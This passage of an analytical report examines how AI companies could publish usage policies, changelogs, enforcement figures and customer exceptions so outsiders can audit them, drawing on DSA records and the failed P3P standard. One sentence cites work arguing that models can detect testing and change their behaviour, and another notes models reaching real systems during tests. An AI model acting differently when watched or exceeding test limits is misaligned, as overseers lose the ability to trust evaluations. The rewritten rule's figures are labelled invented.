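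Monitors may distort the public's view of AI companies more through their choice of targets than through their errors. Both monitors and prosecutors concentrate on a few famous American developers. OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out has some merit, since Anthropic has also reported that its models reached real systems during tests. But the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious, and ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states suing OpenAI, so more people are exposed to its failures.

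Smaller developers get much less scrutiny, and usage policies get less than safety frameworks. If a company does not appear in the Midas Project's Watchtower log, a reader can't tell whether it kept its promises or whether nobody checked. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every company on the same indicators, but their evidence ends in 2024.

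## What should a usage policy publish so that the public can audit it?

Monitors could cover more companies, and usage policies as well as safety frameworks, if companies published material that was easier to check. Seven formats could help, but hardly anyone has tested them on AI companies' usage policies, so most of the evidence comes from safety frameworks, privacy policies and social media.

| Format | Steps it helps | Closest example today | Evidence that it works |
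|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent dated versions with file hashes | Noticing changes | Anthropic and OpenAI keep old policies online, apparently without hashes | Good for old versions; hashes untested |
| Redline and itemised changelog | Noticing and understanding changes | Anthropic, for most revisions of its safety framework | Moderate, from safety frameworks |
| Numbered rules with an owner, a trigger and evidence | Understanding rules, comparing them with conduct | Parts of Anthropic's usage policy | Indirect |
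| Compliance table with every model | Comparing promises with conduct | Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments | None yet |
| Regular enforcement figures | Comparing promises with conduct | Anthropic's totals, and both companies' EU reports | Mixed, from social media |
| List of customer exceptions | Knowing what the promise is | OpenAI's selected Pentagon clauses | None yet |
| Machine-readable version | Noticing changes, comparing companies | EU templates, for figures but not rules | Discouraging, from privacy policies |

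A dated text or a specific figure gives an investigator something that is either true or false, unlike a phrase such as "may suspend". However, none of these formats makes anyone act on a broken promise.

### Keeping the old versions

The easiest improvement is to keep every version of a usage policy at a permanent address, with the date it took effect. Anthropic still publishes its June 2024 policy, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the version before it. OpenAI links to the previous version from the top of its current policy. Reporters and monitors were able to expose deletions because somebody had an old copy, which is good evidence for this format.

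Readers also need to know that nobody has altered the old copy. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single letter produces a different code. If a company published each policy's hash on the day the policy took effect, anyone with a copy could recompute the hash years later to check that the copy was genuine. Zhu computed hashes for a collection of safety frameworks. Of the nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, two contained material changes.

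A company could replace both the file and the hash, so an outside archive has to hold the hash too. The company could also move rules into pages that the hash doesn't cover. For example, Anthropic uses a support article for its detailed guidelines on products serving children, and an edit to that article would leave the main policy's hash unchanged. The archive therefore needs every document that the policy makes binding.

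### Listing what changed

Zhu's findings on silent revisions support publishing both a redline and an itemised changelog, though Zhu traced only one redlined revision in full. Readers may still learn very little from a changelog. ConductAtlas has preserved one that OpenAI used to print in its usage policy. In the entry for 10 January 2024, the day OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, the company wrote that it had made its policies "clearer". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) is longer, but one item is "Clarified protections for children and teens and requirements for high-stakes uses." Readers can't tell from that item whether the protections or the requirements became stricter.

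Prose summaries have the same weakness. According to the news report *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, Anthropic did not highlight a change to its weapons rules when it summarised its 2025 policy revision. The previous rules banned weapons in general terms, and the revision specifically named biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. This made the policy more specific, so companies can leave out even changes that reflect well on them.

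A useful entry would give the rule's number, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and one of four labels: stronger, weaker, mixed, or no change intended. The last label may be the most valuable because it is also a promise. In *Usage policy update*, Anthropic wrote of its reworded law enforcement rules, "This update does not change what is allowed or prohibited". If Anthropic later allowed a police use that the old wording banned, critics could quote that sentence.

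Companies could disguise a weakening by labeling it "mixed" or hide it among fifty trivial entries. Readers could at least detect a false label by checking it against the two texts published beside it.

The EU's Code of Practice already requires a changelog for safety frameworks, explaining how and why the document changed. Zhu notes that a company can meet this duty with a vague line about a whole group of commitments. The EU's AI Office receives each update within five business days, so it could check for omissions under the current rules. Companies have no equivalent duty to the Office for usage policies.

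### Numbering the rules and reporting on each one

If each rule had a permanent number, changelog entries, enforcement figures and user complaints could all refer to the same rule. Anthropic numbers its 11 high-risk areas and six kinds of risky physical action, but not its bans. Each rule would also need the five parts of a checkable rule.

Nobody appears to have tested whether numbering the rules in a usage policy helps people audit it. The case for numbering relies on other work, such as the plagiarism hunters' success with small, separately sourced findings. If a company renumbered everything at each revision, figures for each rule could no longer be compared over time. Retiring old numbers instead of reusing them would prevent that. A company could also undermine numbering by writing triggers so narrow that a rule almost never applied.

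A company could go further by publishing a compliance table with each new model, listing its promises, whether it had kept each one, and a link to the evidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* comes closest, since it matches the company's practices to its pledges, but it is a single page for the whole company and doesn't report on each model or each usage rule.

The main benefit of a table is that a blank cell is easy to see. The allegation that OpenAI had left risk tiers out of its system cards took about three months to reach the press. A table with a row for the risk tier would have shown any omission on the day a card was published.

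But the company would fill in the table itself, and it could be wrong without knowing it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters are part of its safety framework, but the same thing could happen with a usage policy. If Anthropic had published a table halfway through those months, it might have marked the filters as working because nobody had checked whether they ran on contractors' chats.

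Reports on whether a commitment was kept should allow the answer "not tested", alongside "kept", "broken" and "not applicable". Test results also have limits. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure helps less once models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about enforcement

The broadest totals come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects such figures, lists 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, so bans rose almost eightfold.

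The figures don't show why bans rose. More people may have misused Claude, Anthropic may have become better at catching them, or a few operators may have opened thousands of accounts automatically. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 it described its bans as a response to usage policy violations, but its current page also includes breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. If the new total includes people who signed up from unsupported countries, much of the rise may be unrelated to fraud or weapons.

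Auditors need to know what share of bans were mistaken and what share of violations the company missed. Anthropic publishes neither figure. It overturned about 11% of the bans that people appealed, but 96.5% of banned accounts never appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The actual number is probably between the two, because people who were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal.

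The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% in the second half of 2025 to 11%. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Rechecking a random sample of bans would show which explanation is right.

Anthropic publishes separate figures for only one type of violation, child sexual abuse. It sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. It lists 12,614 matches with known images, 2,018 classifier detections and 193 other cases, which add up to 254 fewer than the total. Outsiders can ask about this gap only because Anthropic published the breakdown as well as the total.

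OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child safety reports for the same period and 794 government requests for user data, but no totals for bans or appeals. The number of child safety reports depends on how many people use each product and what they upload, so OpenAI's larger number does not show that it enforces its rules better or has a worse problem. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company detects violations, punishes them and handles appeals, but gives no figures.

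Both companies publish more detail under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services. The law's standard templates break enforcement down by type of violation, how the company found it and what the company did. That is close to an enforcement figure for each rule, but the coverage is narrow. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of the Claude.ai website and app, and Anthropic notes that the templates do not always suit such a service. OpenAI lists ChatGPT, its search feature and three other services, but not its API, which businesses use to build their own products.

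How a company counts its enforcement actions also matters. OpenAI files warnings under "suspension" and may count several actions against one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. If it sent 900 warnings and suspended 100 accounts, the report would show 1,000 suspensions. It also calculates some response times from the medians of smaller categories without weighting them by number of cases, so a category with five slow cases can count as much as one with 5,000 quick ones.

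The companies' misuse reports are much more vivid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI report, which covered romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

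These reports show that the companies enforce some of their rules against some serious offenders, but not how often, because the companies choose which cases to include and can describe only the ones they caught. Anthropic warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse".

### When platforms had to record every decision

Large social media platforms already publish far more than AI companies do. Since September 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required them to send a "statement of reasons" for every moderation decision in the EU to the public DSA Transparency Database. This database is the best precedent for public enforcement records, though it covers social media posts and accounts, not AI usage policies.

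Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest platforms submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. X reported no use of automation in the database, but in its own report it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. X's report also listed about 2.05 million actions in 54 days, while the company submitted only 466,400 statements to the database in 100 days. TikTok's reported rate of automated removal was 95% in the database and 45% in its own report.

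The researchers found these contradictions because each platform had published two accounts of the same work. Some contradictions had innocent causes. For example, Snapchat recorded complaints from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any, apparently because Snapchat ran its own programme with the same name.

The records had not improved much a year later. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024. Platforms put about 41% of their decisions in a catch-all category, compared with 43% at the start. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records that listed content as moderated before it was published. A simple program could have rejected those records.

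Specific labels helped where platforms used them. In September 2024, LinkedIn took action against an unusually large number of comments and labelled them as harmful to elections or public debate. Because of this label, Tessa and colleagues could connect the surge with the elections, which they could not do for most other surges.

The database's design is partly to blame. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study, found that it leaves platforms a lot of discretion. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that public records of individual decisions must also leave out personal data. Outsiders can count the decisions but usually can't judge whether a particular one was right.

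AI companies should probably publish totals for each rule rather than a record of each decision, because most chats are private and outsiders would have little to compare a record with. The totals should have few optional fields and no catch-all category, and software should reject impossible entries. Someone with inside access should also recheck a sample, because outsiders will rarely have a second set of figures to compare with the totals.

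### The failure of machine-readable privacy policies

Companies could also publish their rules in a standard format that software can read. Websites tried this with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published in 2002 by the standards body the World Wide Web Consortium. A site described its privacy practices in a full machine-readable policy, and could summarise its use of cookies, the small files that track visitors, in a string of short codes.

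Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser used the summaries to decide which cookies to block, but it did not check whether the summaries were true. Site operators therefore had a reason to send whatever codes would keep their cookies from being blocked.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected these summaries from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, or 34%. They looked only for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so the share that misdescribed a site's practices could have been higher. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a summary, and 21 of those summaries contained errors. About 79% of the sites lacked the full policy that the standard required.

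Many errors were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid summaries that people had recommended as a way around the browser's cookie blocking. About 98% of the invalid summaries left the cookies unblocked. Omitting a code could even help a site, because the standard treated a missing code as a statement that the site did not engage in that practice. By 2010, US regulators had taken no action over a false coded policy, although Leon and colleagues thought they had the authority to act.

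P3P failed under an incentive that AI usage policies don't yet face, since no browser blocks a chatbot for having the wrong codes. They would face it if large customers began using software to choose suppliers by their coded policies. A coded summary can also contradict the written policy. An earlier study cited by Leon and colleagues found such conflicts at all 21 popular sites it checked.

A safer design would add rule numbers, dates and labels to the binding text, so that no second version could contradict it. That would make companies' policies easier to compare, but it would not make a vague rule more precise.

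### Listing the exceptions

Outsiders can't audit a rule if they don't know who is exempt from it. Anthropic's usage policy allows special terms for some government customers and adjusted safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life sciences users, but it does not disclose how many customers have different terms or which rules those terms change.

A public list of exceptions could give each one's rule number, kind of customer, substitute safeguard, and start and review dates. If the company withheld something, it would describe what it removed and why, much as SB 53 requires for safety frameworks. No AI company appears to publish such a list.

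The easiest way to game a published list of customer exceptions would be to write a single entry such as "government customers, various rules". Requiring a count of exceptions for each rule would make that harder. A company could also rewrite the main rule so that a customer no longer needed an exception, but the changelog would show that change.

### One clause, rewritten

Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots, and AI agents that communicate with people outside a business, to disclose that they are AI. The notice must appear at least "at the beginning of each chat session or in the product interface". It doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude. The June 2024 version of the usage policy covered "customer-facing chatbots" and did not specify where or when the notice should appear.

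This rule is already easier to check than most in the policy. Its main weakness is the phrase "in the product interface", which a business might satisfy with small print at the bottom of a page. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that serves only other companies counts as consumer-facing. The version below fixes both problems. Its wording, dates and figures are invented.

> **Rule 12.1.** A business that uses Claude to communicate with people outside the business must tell each person, in or before the first reply, that they are dealing with an AI from Anthropic. Within 14 days, Anthropic will answer every complaint that includes a dated screenshot.

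> **Changelog, 1 March 2027.** This version strengthens the rule in three ways. A notice elsewhere in the interface no longer counts, the notice must name Anthropic, and the rule now clearly covers chatbots for business customers. This version also adds a requirement that Anthropic answer complaints within 14 days. These changes respond to reports from users who could not find the notices.

> From March to August 2027, the company received 1,200 complaints and answered 1,100 of them on time. It confirmed 310 violations and issued 260 warnings and 50 suspensions. Ten of the 40 appeals succeeded. In a random check at the end of August, 35 of 500 chatbots gave no notice.

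Some businesses would object to naming their supplier, but there is some precedent for asking them to. In 2024 Anthropic told businesses that used Claude for high-risk decisions to disclose that they were using "our services", which arguably meant naming the company.

Under the new rule, anyone could open a chatbot, look for the notice, save a screenshot and complain to Anthropic. After 14 days, they would know whether Anthropic had kept its promise to answer. Monitors could also pool their complaints. If they had sent 1,500 and Anthropic reported receiving only 1,200, they would have evidence that its figure was wrong.

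The random check would let the public estimate what share of violations Anthropic catches, which the count of violations alone can't show. The check found no notice in 7% of chatbots, with a margin of error from about 5% to 10%. If businesses were running 20,000 such chatbots, about 1,400 would still be breaking the rule. Assuming that the 310 confirmed offenders had fixed their chatbots, Anthropic would have caught 310 of roughly 1,710 violations, or 18%.

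Much would stay hidden. A chatbot that conceals that it is an AI also conceals who made it, so a user might not know where to complain. Outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic had chosen the 500 chatbots at random, or that it treated its largest customers as strictly as small ones. They also could not test chatbots that require a company login.

Even so, this rule suits public auditing unusually well. Anthropic can see the text that passes through its model but usually not the web page around it, so a user may have better evidence than Anthropic. The reverse is true for the ban on phishing emails, so outsiders would depend on the enforcement line even if the rule and changelog were perfectly worded.

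### What automated readers can check

Language models make it practical to compare every version of every policy. Outsiders can use one to match the old rules with the new ones and flag those that may have become weaker, which used to take a trained person days.

Automated monitors also raise false alarms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) of 26 July logged a change to OpenAI's usage policy and then reported that the old and new texts were identical. In February, ConductAtlas recorded the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a high-severity change to Anthropic's usage policy, although Anthropic may not have edited the policy. Comparing hashes of the plain text would have prevented the first error, and requiring each record to quote the old and new wording would probably have prevented the second.

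Open Terms Archive checks 56 documents twice a day, which is about 41,000 checks a year. If one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, a person would have to dismiss about 41 false alarms a year. A small organisation could manage that, but a monitor that published every alert without review would soon lose its readers' trust.

Zhu's study of safety frameworks used a better safeguard. The model had to support its decisions with exact quotations, and Zhu checked all 2,130 of them against the documents. This catches invented text but not poor judgement. Three runs of the same model scored 0.86 for agreement with one another on whether companies had announced their changes, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only about 0.7 for agreement with Zhu's decisions at that stage. Consistent answers therefore do not prove that a model is right, but a person can use its disagreements to find decisions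 to recheck, as Zhu did.

Reducing the effort of reading does little to help with the fourth step, comparing promises with conduct. A model could compare enforcement figures across companies and flag impossible totals, but only if the companies publish those figures.

### Security, confidentiality, cost and weaker promises

Companies can reasonably object that attackers read their reports too. A figure for missed violations is the riskiest to publish, because a fraudster who learned that filters miss 40% of phishing requests would have good reason to keep trying. The company could delay that figure or give it only to an independent evaluator. The objection is much weaker for six-month totals of bans and appeals. Anthropic's misuse report already describes attackers' methods in detail and names their malware, which reveals more than a total would.

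Customers may not want competitors to know about their special terms, so a published list of exceptions could describe kinds of customer instead of naming them. If only one customer fit a description, the company would have to merge categories or redact the entry to avoid identifying them. Ordinary users have a stronger claim to confidentiality, and estimating how many violations a company misses means examining a random sample of their chats, most of them innocent. Automated review with strict access rules would reduce that intrusion but not eliminate it.

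Most of the formats would take companies little work. Software can produce a redline or a hash in seconds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already fill in the EU's templates. But rechecking a sample of 1,000 bans at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. If 5% of the sampled bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A small developer would need nearly as large a sample for the same precision, so regulators could reasonably accept a rougher estimate from it.

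The incentive to promise less is harder to overcome. If a company has to report on every numbered rule, it can shorten the report by deleting rules or merging them into one broad ban. A changelog would expose the deletion but not prevent it. A stronger remedy is for someone outside the company to set the list of harms the company must report on, as the EU's templates do. A company that dropped its rule on fraud would then still have to fill in the row for fraud and explain why it had no rule to enforce.

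Penalties would also need to avoid discouraging disclosure. X's transparency report was arguably the most detailed of the eight that Trujillo and colleagues compared, which made X's contradictions easier to find. If regulators punished only contradictions, companies would learn to avoid penalties by publishing less. Regulators could remove much of that incentive by requiring the same figures from every company and penalising false or missing figures, but not high ones.
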